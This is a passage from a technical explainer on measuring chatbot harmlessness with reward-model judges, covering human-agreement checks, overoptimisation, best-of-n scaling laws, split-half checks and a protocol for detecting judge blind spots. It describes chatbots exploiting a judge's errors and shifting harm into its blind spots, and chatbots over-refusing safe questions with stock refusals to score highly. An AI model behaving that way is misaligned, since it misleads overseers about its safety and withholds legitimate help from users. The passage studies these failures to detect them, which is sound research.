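0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 53%

of pairs. The margin shrinks, but B still comes first. Now suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when A's response is better and 70% of the time when B's is, perhaps because it likes A's style. B's win rate becomes

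0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 43%

and A comes first. The judge's overall accuracy is 79%, almost the same as before.

Zhou and colleagues had seen reward models favour a particular model, which made the scores unreliable, so they avoided mixing responses from several large models in one of their experiments.

With more than two chatbots, Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the judge's ranking matches people's:

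ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where n is the number of chatbots and d is the difference between a chatbot's two ranks. A perfect match gives 1 and a reversed ranking gives −1.

Liu and colleagues trained the same chatbot against four different reward models, then had people compare each version's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. Starling-34B also scored the four versions, which allows a small test of its agreement with human raters.

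| Reward model used in training | Average score from Starling-34B | Human win rate, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | −8.5 | 63% |
| Ziya-7B | −8.2 | 68% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −7.7 | 86% |
| Starling-7B | −7.5 | 89% |

The rankings match, so ρ is 1. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two random rankings of four items match one time in 24, and swapping the top two would have lowered ρ to 0.8. The top-ranked version had also been trained against a reward model related to the judge. The prompts came from both parts of the dataset, so the ranking covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

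Anthropic's own results are less reassuring. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of a chatbot from different stages of training. The chatbot improved, but the Elo ratings from these comparisons did not match the reward model's predictions. Ganguli and colleagues found a trend with chatbot size in the reward model's scores that did not appear in the ratings given by the people who attacked the chatbot.

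A judge's rank on a benchmark isn't conclusive either. Zhou and colleagues had several reward models each choose the best of five responses, then scored the chosen responses on outside tests, including a set of harmful requests called AdvBench. Reward models that ranked higher on RMB tended to choose better responses, but their rank on RewardBench was a poor predictor of how well they chose. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used reward models to train chatbots, had people on a large public platform compare the chatbots, and looked for the reward-model metrics that best predicted those comparisons. Their benchmark includes 16,038 human preference pairs from 20 language models, according to their introduction to it, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. But these pairs record general preference,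 so they can't show by themselves that a judge ranks chatbots correctly on harmlessness.

### Designing a human check

The most useful check compares the judge's verdicts with people's on responses that the chatbots under evaluation gave to the same prompts. With about 400 random pairs, a measured agreement rate of 80% will usually be within 4 points of the true rate. Many checks are much smaller. *SHARD* (2026), which tests a method for making chatbots safer and more helpful, used 50 pairs to check a language-model judge. The judge agreed with the human majority on helpfulness 76% of the time, with a margin of error of about 12 points. If the judge's verdict depends on many small score gaps, it helps to add an extra sample of those pairs and report it separately, so that it doesn't distort the overall figure.

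The rest of *SHARD*'s design is a good starting point. Three people compared each pair without knowing which model wrote which response, and could choose A, B or a tie. For harmlessness, the instructions should define harm and explain how to treat refusals, since raters who use their own definitions will answer different questions. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time would then agree with the labels in 82% of pairs, compared with 74% with a single rater. Extra raters won't correct a mistake they all share, so pairs that require expertise should go to experts.

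An evaluator can check each rater's consistency by showing them some pairs twice, with the order reversed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in small-sample conditions. Demographics, ideology and psychological measures explained little or none of the inconsistency, so an evaluator can't screen for it in advance. It is safest to report results with and without the inconsistent raters.

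HH-RLHF left out the information that ties contain. A pairwise judge almost never gives two responses the same score, so counting every human tie as a mistake would understate its accuracy. A better measure is pair accuracy on the pairs where people had a preference, reported alongside the share of ties and the judge's average score gap on them. If people call 40% of pairs ties but the judge gives those pairs large gaps, its scores reflect something that people don't regard as harm.

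Leaving out one rater at a time can show whether the judge disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) does this with three raters who scored individual responses. It compares each rater with the average of the other two, then compares the judge with the same average. A judge that does as well as the left-out rater is about as close to the group as a typical member. If it does much worse, noisy labels can't fully explain its disagreement with the raters. With pairwise choices, the same method works on pairs where the other two raters agree.

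Ratings of single responses as safe or unsafe need more care, because most responses from a modern chatbot are safe. If two raters each call 5% of responses unsafe, they will agree on 90.5% by chance, so an agreement rate of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) deals with this by reporting the percentage of exact agreement alongside Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and Gwet's AC2, which works better when most ratings fall in one category.

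These figures should be reported separately for each chatbot. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated harmfulness on a five-point scale, and their alpha ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o's responses to 0.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. A comparison of two chatbots should split the pairs by which chatbot people preferred and give the judge's accuracy on each group. If accuracy is 90% in one group and 70% in the other, the judge's win rate may rank the wrong chatbot first.

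## How optimising against the judge distorts the score

A judge's scores can match human ratings well for ordinary chatbots but stop matching them once a developer trains a chatbot to score highly. Suppose the judge mistakenly adds half a point to any response that recommends a therapist. For a chatbot trained without the judge, this error adds a little noise to the score. A chatbot being trained for high scores will recommend therapists more and more often, and the error will become a large part of its score.

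Researchers study this distortion by comparing a proxy score, which training or selection pushes up, with a reference score from a more trusted source, such as human raters or a separate model. Overoptimisation means pushing the proxy score past the point where the reference score stops improving. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by improving the behaviour the judge is supposed to measure.

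### Five ways to optimise against a judge

Developers can optimise a chatbot against its judge in several ways, some of them unintentional. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Route | What the developer does | Which of the judge's errors can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Trains the chatbot over many steps to raise this judge's score | Any error that training happens to find, including errors on text the original chatbot would almost never write |
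| Best-of-n selection | Generates n responses to each prompt and keeps the one this judge scores highest | Errors on responses the chatbot already writes |
| Filtering training data | Keeps the examples this judge scores highest and trains the chatbot on them | Similar errors, weakened because the chatbot copies the examples imperfectly |
| Choosing checkpoints or settings | Trains several versions and keeps the one with the highest score | Lucky results, and any version's chance match with the judge's tastes |
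| Training on the same labels | Trains the chatbot on HH-RLHF, which also trained the judge | Only the errors that the judge learned from the labels |

Whether sampling or reinforcement learning distorts the score more depends on how strongly the developer optimises against the judge. Choosing the best of several thousand responses can distort the score more than a short run of reinforcement learning.

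Ganguli and colleagues' RLHF and rejection-sampling assistants are examples of the two strongest ways of optimising against the judge. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* lists a single set of reward models for both training and evaluation, including Ray2333's harmless model. A good harmlessness score in such a paper may partly reflect how well the method raises that particular model's scores.

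Selecting a checkpoint by the judge's score also optimises against the judge, and is easier to overlook. *PragReST* (2026), which trains language models to understand implied meaning, saved a checkpoint after every training step and kept the one that scored highest on new questions. The scores came from the same judge that had supplied the training reward, but the paper reported its results on separate benchmarks. This matters because the selected checkpoint was chosen for its high score, so a harmlessness paper that reports that score tends to overstate how harmless the model is.

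A chatbot and a judge that are both trained on HH-RLHF can learn the same mistakes, even if the chatbot is never optimised against the judge. If workers tended to prefer an empty reply to a risky one, the chatbot learns to write empty replies and the judge learns to reward them. Pant chose OpenAssistant's v2 model partly because its training data included HH-RLHF, which made it seem well suited to judging harmlessness. Sharing that data is also a reason for caution when the chatbot being judged was trained on it too.

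Using a larger judge only partly solves this. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* evaluates its chatbot with larger reward models than the ones it trains against. The larger models probably avoid some errors specific to the smaller ones, but if both sizes were trained on HH-RLHF, they share any flaws that come from its labels.

### How far a chatbot has moved

The usual measure of how much optimisation has changed a chatbot is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original chatbot gives response y to prompt x, and let π(y|x) be the probability after optimisation. Then

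KL = average of ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where the average is over responses from the optimised chatbot. It is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose the original chatbot refuses a fifth of harmful requests, and the new version always refuses but uses the same mix of refusals. Every response it gives has become five times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln 5, or about 1.6.

For best-of-n selection, nobody has to estimate the divergence from samples. If ties are rare, it depends only on n:

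KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling grows slowly with n, from 1.8 at n = 16 to 5.9 at n = 1,000. The top-scoring tenth of a chatbot's responses has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3, from the full set, about the same as best-of-26.

Reinforcement learning can diverge much further from the original chatbot than best-of-n can, because each step starts from the result of the last one, while best-of-n always draws from the original. In Bai and colleagues' training runs, the divergence typically stayed below 100. By the formula above, best-of-n would not reach 100 for any practical n.

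KL divergence is still a poor way to compare methods, because a chatbot can diverge a lot from its starting model in ways unrelated to the judge's score, such as switching to British spelling, or raise its score a lot with a small change.

### How the reference score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the reference score changes as the divergence grows. Human labels would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a chatbot against each smaller model and used the gold model to check the result.

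Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. They found that two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: reference score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: reference score = d(α − β ln d)

Both formulas give the gain over the original chatbot, whose score is set to zero. Broadly, α describes how quickly optimisation helps and β how strongly overoptimisation reduces the gain. Their values depend on the optimisation method and the judge.

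The table applies the best-of-n formula with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.3, and assumes that the proxy score is 1.2d. That assumption is a simplification. Gao and colleagues found the proxy score harder to predict than the reference score, though it eventually rose roughly in line with d.

| n | KL divergence | Proxy score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
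| 16 | 1.84 | 1.63 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.92 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.80 | 0.16 |

The reference score peaks where d = α/(2β), which is 1.67 here and corresponds to an n of about 43. The peak is quite flat, so going from 16 responses to 43 nearly triples the number of responses generated but raises the reference score by only 0.03. By n = 1,000 the chatbot has lost about a fifth of its best gain, while its proxy score has kept rising. Someone who saw only the proxy scores would conclude that best-of-60,000 was the safest system in the table, when it is barely better than the original chatbot.

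For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The same illustrative values would put it at a divergence of about 106, but this isn't directly comparable with the best-of-n peak because the real values differ between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the chatbot and to overoptimise it. When they plotted the reference score against the proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

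The best-of-n formula was chosen using results up to n = 1,000, then tested on a new experiment that went up to n = 60,000. A formula that fit the original data only by chance could easily have failed this test.

In the same experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, so overoptimisation set in more slowly. More training data also reduced overoptimisation, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger chatbots gained less from optimisation because their answers were better to begin with, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was almost the same as for smaller chatbots. If these results carry over to harmlessness, a small judge such as Ray2333's is easier to exploit than a larger one trained on the same labels, whichever chatbot it scores.

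These results are limited because the "gold" reference was itself a model. Its labels matched its preferences exactly, whereas the labels in HH-RLHF don't always match what people wanted. That mismatch could cause further damage that neither formula captures. The prompts were also general instructions, not attacks. The shape of the curves is probably a good guide for a harmlessness judge, but the published values of α and β are not a reliable basis for choosing a safe n.

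### Selecting on noise

Some of the distortion requires only that the judge makes random errors. Suppose that each response's proxy score is its true score plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. A response with a very high proxy score is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky. The real part of the gain is

real gain = apparent gain × Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(noise) )

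where Var is the variance. If noise and signal have equal variance, half the apparent gain is real. For example, if the true scores and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses will on average appear to be 2.5 points better than a typical one, and will really be 1.25 points better. If the noise has three times the variance of the true scores, only a quarter of the gain is real.

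Even if the judge's scores were completely random, picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses would raise the average score by about 1.8 standard deviations without making the chatbot any better.

Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. It affects the choice between versions of a chatbot as well as the choice between responses. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best-looking of K versions overstates its true gain:

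overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the versions' measured scores, h² is the share of that variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten versions, κ is 1.54. If their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and half the variance is noise, the top score is about 0.08 points too high. This error is larger than the 0.06-point rise Sun and van der Schaar got by going from 30 responses to 50.

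Keeping any change that raises the score has a similar effect. Suppose a change really lowers a chatbot's harmlessness by 0.1 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The change will still raise the measured score about 16% of the time, by an average of 0.05 points when it does.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds the same problem in public leaderboards, where the top model's score tends to be too high. Keeping the test questions private doesn't prevent this, because the error comes from picking the highest score, not from leaked answers. Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes the part of the error that came from luck on the old ones. But if the judge consistently gives extra points for something like mentioning therapists, that bias will raise the score on any set of prompts.

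### Why more selection can make a chatbot worse

Under these assumptions, random noise can shrink the real gain but can't reverse it, because a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. They think this happened mainly because optimisation pushes responses beyond the range of the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops being useful.

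The reference score can also fall if bad responses get more variable scores than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. With few responses, the average scores mostly decide which side wins. With many, the most extreme scores decide it. If correct responses have the higher mean μ but incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation σ, the incorrect ones catch up at roughly

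n = exp( (μ_correct − μ_incorrect)² / ( 2(σ_incorrect − σ_correct)² ) )

Suppose correct responses score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones and have a standard deviation of 1. Incorrect responses catch up at an n of about 3,000 if their standard deviation is 1.25, and at about 7 if it is 1.5. The formula is only approximate, especially for small n, but it shows how much depends on the few bad responses with unusually high scores. Yano and colleagues studied problems with checkable answers. Harm is harder to divide into right and wrong, but a harmlessness judge could also score erratically on kinds of bad response that were rare in its training data.

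Pair accuracy barely reflects these extreme cases. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge that was perfect except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. Even when this affected only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, a gentler selection rule beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from around n = 50. Most random pairs would not include a response from that top 5%, whereas best-of-50 selects one more than 90% of the time.

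In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained reward models with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, then used them to select from 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A larger reward model again stood in for people and provided the reference score. In some runs the reference score rose and then fell. Where the small model's scores disagreed with the reference from the start, it was best not to select at all.

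Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true score can change direction at most once as n grows, which would mean that a developer who finds a peak need not look for another. As worded, the theorem is too broad, because it allows almost any relationship between the true score and the judge's ranking. Suppose the acceptable responses are those between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the judge's scores, plus the top 0.01%. Best-of-n then selects an acceptable response 45% of the time at n = 1, 75% at n = 4, 2% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 10,000. Such erratic patterns may be rare with real judges, but the assumption of a single peak still needs checking.

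### What happened at Anthropic

While Anthropic was still building HH-RLHF, many of its RLHF policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For instance, they would recommend therapy and professional help if a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues came to believe that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues compared a 52-billion-parameter policy's scores with those of the responses in the comparison data. On red-teaming prompts, the policy scored in the upper tail of the harmless data. The reward model had been trained on few responses that good, so its scores in that range were less reliable. On helpfulness prompts, the policy scored well within the usual range, which left room for improvement. Bai and colleagues expected such a chatbot to be very difficult to red-team but not very helpful.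 Its harmlessness score alone would not have shown that it was unhelpful.

Refusing is the easiest way to get a high score. A chatbot only has to recognise a harmful request and produce a stock phrase, and the same phrase works for almost any harmful request. Explaining the problem well or calming someone down is far harder, and a good explanation has to fit the specific request.

The KL divergence gives a rough idea of how much further a chatbot must move from its original behaviour to give thoughtful explanations than to refuse. Suppose the original chatbot refuses 20% of harmful requests and writes a thoughtful explanation in response to one in 1,000. Always refusing requires a divergence of 1.6, while always giving a thoughtful explanation requires 6.9. Best-of-n also favours refusals, since a batch of 16 responses has a 97% chance of containing at least one refusal and a less than 2%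 chance of containing a thoughtful explanation.

The judge also gives little extra reward for a good explanation, since HH-RLHF contains few pairs in which one was preferred to an empty reply. Tanwar and Atanasova found that harmless-only judges usually score a refusal higher even when the request is safe, so these judges don't discourage the chatbot from refusing too much. The chatbot therefore learns to refuse early in training, and learning to give better replies adds little to its score.

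Some of the resulting gain is real. If a chatbot used to give instructions for a robbery and now refuses, it has become less harmful and should score higher. The distortion grows once the chatbot already refuses nearly every harmful request. After that, it can raise its score only by refusing in the style the judge scores highest, or by treating a larger share of safe questions as dangerous. A rise from a low score is therefore better evidence of real improvement than an equal rise from a high one.

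Newer chatbots have the same tendency. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, write that safety training often makes language models more likely to refuse harmless prompts. They add that teaching a model to reason before answering doesn't remove the problem, since the reasoning can just justify a response the model was going to give anyway.

### Training without a separate reward model

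Direct preference methods such as DPO train a chatbot without a separate reward model for it to exploit. To test whether over-optimisation still occurs, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven settings for how far each model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people.

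All three methods showed overoptimisation. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, although IPO was less affected and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. With the loosest settings, models often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so these results don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

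A preference pair only affects the balance between its own two responses, which helps to explain the decline. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the starting model gives each the same probability, and the data contain two conflicting labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. They are equally likely in a model that gives them 50% each, but also in one that gives them 5% each and the third response 90%. The loss doesn't discourage the model from writing the third response, even though nobody judged it.

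Rafailov and colleagues saw similar curves when they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data with DPO and SLiC. So a developer can overoptimise on HH-RLHF without using an HH-RLHF reward model. Even if a chatbot was trained with DPO, an HH-RLHF judge may score it unfairly, because the chatbot may have learned the labels' mistakes and started producing kinds of text that nobody labelled.

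The usual training statistics would not show the decline. Among models of the same size, the share of preference pairs that a model ranked correctly was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries.

### The role of training data in the 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues found that more training data made a reward model harder to exploit, but they could not find a tidy formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If a reward model learned from M comparisons and the chatbot may move by a divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

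√( min( ln M, K ) )

While the amount of optimisation, K, is small, it limits the gain. Once K exceeds about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, the gain is limited by the data instead, and further optimisation adds risk without benefit. The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows only logarithmically with M.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for M itself. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the logarithm is better established than the square root. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise changed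 about a third of the labels.

If the achievable gain is proportional to √(ln M), expanding the harmless part of HH-RLHF from 44,000 comparisons to 440,000 would raise the gain by only about 10%. Even this may be optimistic, because the experiment's noise was random, and more labels would not correct a consistent preference for empty replies.

Developers can't yet use the formula to decide when to stop optimising. The full version replaces M with the number of comparisons relevant to a given prompt, and nobody knows that number for HH-RLHF. Aouad and colleagues also used a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning instead of actual training, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

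A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score may help less than its accuracy suggests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes research in which such reward models consistently beat, on validation tasks, models that gave a score directly. The advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers used the models to train chatbots. High accuracy on ordinary preference pairs is therefore weak evidence that a judge's scores will stay reliable after a developer has optimised against them.

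## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

Real improvements and exploited errors both raise the score used in training, so detecting reward hacking requires a second measurement that has played no part in training. The best one is to have people compare versions of the chatbot from different points in training. Bai and colleagues did this for some of their chatbots, but it is slow and expensive, so they also devised a cheaper check.

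### The split-half check

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a test for reward hacking that uses two reward models, each trained on a separate half of the comparison data. Chatbots are optimised against the first model, and the second is used only to measure the result. Both scores should rise if a chatbot really improves, but only the first should rise if it exploits an error that only the first model makes.

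The two models' scores have different zero points, so Bai and colleagues scored the same few thousand held-out samples with each model and subtracted that model's average score. This aligns the zero points but not the units. A more confident model spreads its scores more widely, so it shows a larger gain from the same improvement. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation on the held-out samples removes most of that difference.

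The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave the higher score. The researchers repeated the experiment with chatbots of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Chatbots trained against small reward models eventually did poorly when the 52-billion-parameter reward model scored them, which fits Gao and colleagues' later finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit. The 150,000 figure isn't a safe limit for other projects, because these chatbots could write only 32 tokens (about 24 words) per response, which left little room for some kinds of hacking.

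Checking scores against a second reward model can only find errors that the two models don't share. Suppose training raises the score from the first model by 3 points. Of these, 1 point is real improvement, 1.5 points come from an error that both models make, and 0.5 points come from an error that only the first model makes. The score from the second model then rises by 2.5 points. The developer sees a gap of 0.5 points and concludes that five sixths of the gain is real, when only a third of it is.

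Reward models trained on separate halves of HH-RLHF are likely to share errors, because both halves contain choices by the same workers, who followed the same instructions and mostly compared responses from the same early assistant. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the two models' failures might be correlated and called the experiments inconclusive for that reason. A narrow gap between the two models' scores is therefore only weak evidence that there is no hacking, though a widening gap is good evidence of it.

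Some gaps between reward model scores and human ratings have causes other than reward hacking. When crowdworkers compared versions of Anthropic's final chatbots, the improvement was much smaller than the reward model had predicted. The reward model had scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had begun, whereas the workers talked to the chatbots from the start. Using the reward model to score the workers' own conversations removed a significant part of the discrepancy. The reward model and human raters should therefore judge the same responses before anyone attributes a gap to reward hacking.

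### Choosing a held-out judge

A held-out judge that learned from different labels avoids the main weakness of the split-half check. There are three kinds to choose from.

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another reward model, trained on other data | Can rank two responses that are both safe | Has no fixed border between safe and unsafe, unless it is a cost model |
| Guard classifier | Judges each response against a written policy | Can't tell a good explanation from a needless refusal, since both are safe |
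| Language-model judge | Can follow a detailed definition of harm, including how to treat refusals | Costs more, and can raise many false alarms |

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tests how well three automated judges agree with people about which responses are harmful. Two are open guard classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The third is Jev, a commercial judge that answers a fixed yes-or-no question with a probability. The test set was WildGuardTest, a collection of responses that people had labelled harmful or harmless. Jev got an F1 score of 0.77, WildGuard got 0.76 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71. F1 combines the share of harmful responses a judge catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. WildGuard may have had a small advantage because the same project produced both the classifier and the test.

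There is less evidence on language-model judges. In a small sample of responses that Jev was unsure about, GPT-4o mini flagged seven of the nine that people called harmful, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered this false alarm rate to 26%. For reward models, the best comparison is still the RMB benchmark.

Agreement between two automatic judges is much weaker evidence than agreement with people, because both judges can be wrong about the same responses. Jev rated 30 of the 267 harmful responses in WildGuardTest safe with high confidence. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. Adding Llama Guard 3 as a second judge would therefore catch about half of Jev's confident misses, compared with about nine in ten if the two judges' mistakes were independent.

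High overall agreement between two judges can hide the mistakes they share. On responses to harmful prompts that Jev was confident about, GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict about 98% of the time. But when people found ten harmful responses among those Jev had confidently passed, GPT-4o mini flagged none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged one each. Ten responses are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they show that a stronger judge doesn't necessarily catch a weaker one's mistakes.

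A guard classifier is a sensible first choice of held-out judge for a chatbot optimised against an HH-RLHF reward model, because it doesn't score refusals higher than other safe responses. It also never penalises refusals of safe prompts, so it needs to be paired with a separate measure of them. A second HH-RLHF reward model is the least useful option, even if it is much larger.

### A four-stage protocol

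Lee and colleagues turned these checks into a procedure for deciding whether a judge is fit to use as a training reward. Jev was their main case, so the results below are not evidence about any HH-RLHF reward model.

Their protocol suits setups in which developers save money by scoring every response with a cheap judge and sending only the low-confidence verdicts to a stronger one. If p is the cheap judge's probability that a response is harmful, its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Nobody checks a response once that confidence exceeds a chosen threshold, so the setup misses harmful responses that the cheap judge labels safe with high confidence.

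| Stage | What the developer does | Result for Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Fixes the wording of the question and sets the confidence threshold | Threshold of 0.93 |
| Offline error checks | Tests the judge on human-labelled responses and compares its mistakes with other judges' | 30 harmful responses passed, no confident false alarms |
| Tracking during training | Measures how much harm the judge confidently passes as the chatbot changes | Depended on the type of reward |
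| Human audit | Has people label responses from the end of training | Other judges had greatly overstated the number of confident misses |

For calibration, the researchers took 100 labelled responses and chose the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the judge's confident verdicts were correct. A sample of 100 is small for this. When the company behind Jev released a new version, the same rule would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two responses, so the researchers kept it at 0.93.

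In the offline checks, Jev confidently passed 11.2% of the harmful responses but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Adding a sentence to a harmful response, such as a claim that it was safe, changed at most 1.7% of the verdicts and none of the confident ones. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but it would have sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge instead of 19%. The new version had almost the same weakness, with 29 confident misses. Rescoring more than 4,000 responses to find this out cost 14 cents, so cost is little reason to skip the check after an update.

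During training, two judges that played no part in the reward scored the chatbot's responses. One was Qwen3Guard, a guard classifier, and the other was gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI. The researchers used them to calculate two figures:

share of harm passed = confident misses / all harmful responses

amount of harm passed = confident misses / all responses to harmful prompts

The share of harmful responses that the judge passes can rise while their number falls. In one run, Qwen3Guard classified 1,030 of every 10,000 responses to harmful prompts as harmful near the start of training, and 300 later on. The number of these that Jev confidently passed fell from 148 to 54, but the share rose from 14% to 18%, because training had removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it couldn't. Someone who looked only at the share would have concluded that the chatbot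 was learning to exploit the judge.

Lee and colleagues therefore base the verdict on how the amount changes. If it falls by more than chance would explain, the judge passes. If it rises by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is moving harm into the blind spot, and the developer needs a different judge or reward. Smaller changes go to the human audit. Lee and colleagues fixed only the calibration rule in advance and drew the other criteria from their results, so the protocol still needs a test on a judge it wasn't designed around.

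### What the type of reward changed

They trained Llama 3.1 8B twice with each of six rewards. The table gives the figures for the first 50 training steps and for the second half of training, with harmfulness judged by Qwen3Guard. The last column gives the share of 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the model complied with after training, compared with 29% before.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Amount of harm passed | Share of harm passed | HarmBench success |
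|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability that the response is safe | 1.5% → 0.5%; 1.7% → 1.3% | 14% → 18%; 13% → 32% | 4%; 15% |
| The same, plus a helpfulness reward on other prompts | 1.3% → 0.5%; 1.4% → 0.5% | 16% → 15%; 11% → 28% | 2%; 3% |
| The same as the first, but GPT-4o mini decides uncertain cases | 1.6% → 2.6%; 1.7% → 2.3% | 14% → 18%; 11% → 20% | 2%; 10% |
| GPT-4o mini's yes-or-no verdict | 1.7% → 2.7%; 2.2% → 2.6% | 12% → 26%; 10% → 20% | 6%; 8% |
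| Jev's probability, rounded to 0 or 1 | 2.4% → 3.9%; 2.0% → 3.7% | 14% → 24%; 10% → 30% | 16%; 17% |
| WildGuard's probability that the response is safe | 0.3% → 0.2%; 0.2% → 0.2% | 3% → 55%; 2% → 33% | 4%; 6% |

The researchers used Jev's unrounded probability in 11 runs, some with the helpfulness reward and some without. The 11 include further runs with other settings and with a second chatbot, Qwen2.5 7B. The amount of harm passed fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven.

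Rounding the same probability to 0 or 1 produced the only significant increases in the amount of harm passed under Qwen3Guard. Those chatbots still scored better on HarmBench than the original chatbot, so a developer who relied only on that benchmark would have accepted the reward.

Rounding discards information that is useful for training. The algorithm wrote eight responses to each prompt and learned from the differences between their rewards. All eight got the same reward on 92% of harmful prompts with the rounded reward, compared with 70–75% with the probability, and the chatbot learned nothing from those prompts. When the rounded rewards differed, the differences were large, so corrections were large and infrequent. Rounding also gave full marks to a response with a 49% probability of being harmful. The two rewards that used GPT-4o mini's yes-or-no verdicts also showed increases on Llama,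 though not significant ones, and no increase on Qwen2.5. The evidence against yes-or-no rewards therefore comes mainly from one chatbot.

The WildGuard result is a good reason to use two held-out judges. The amount of harm passed hardly changed under Qwen3Guard, but under gpt-oss it rose in both runs, and the rise in one of them, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was significant. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 late responses behind that rise as unsafe. Nobody checked these responses by hand, so it isn't clear which judge was right.

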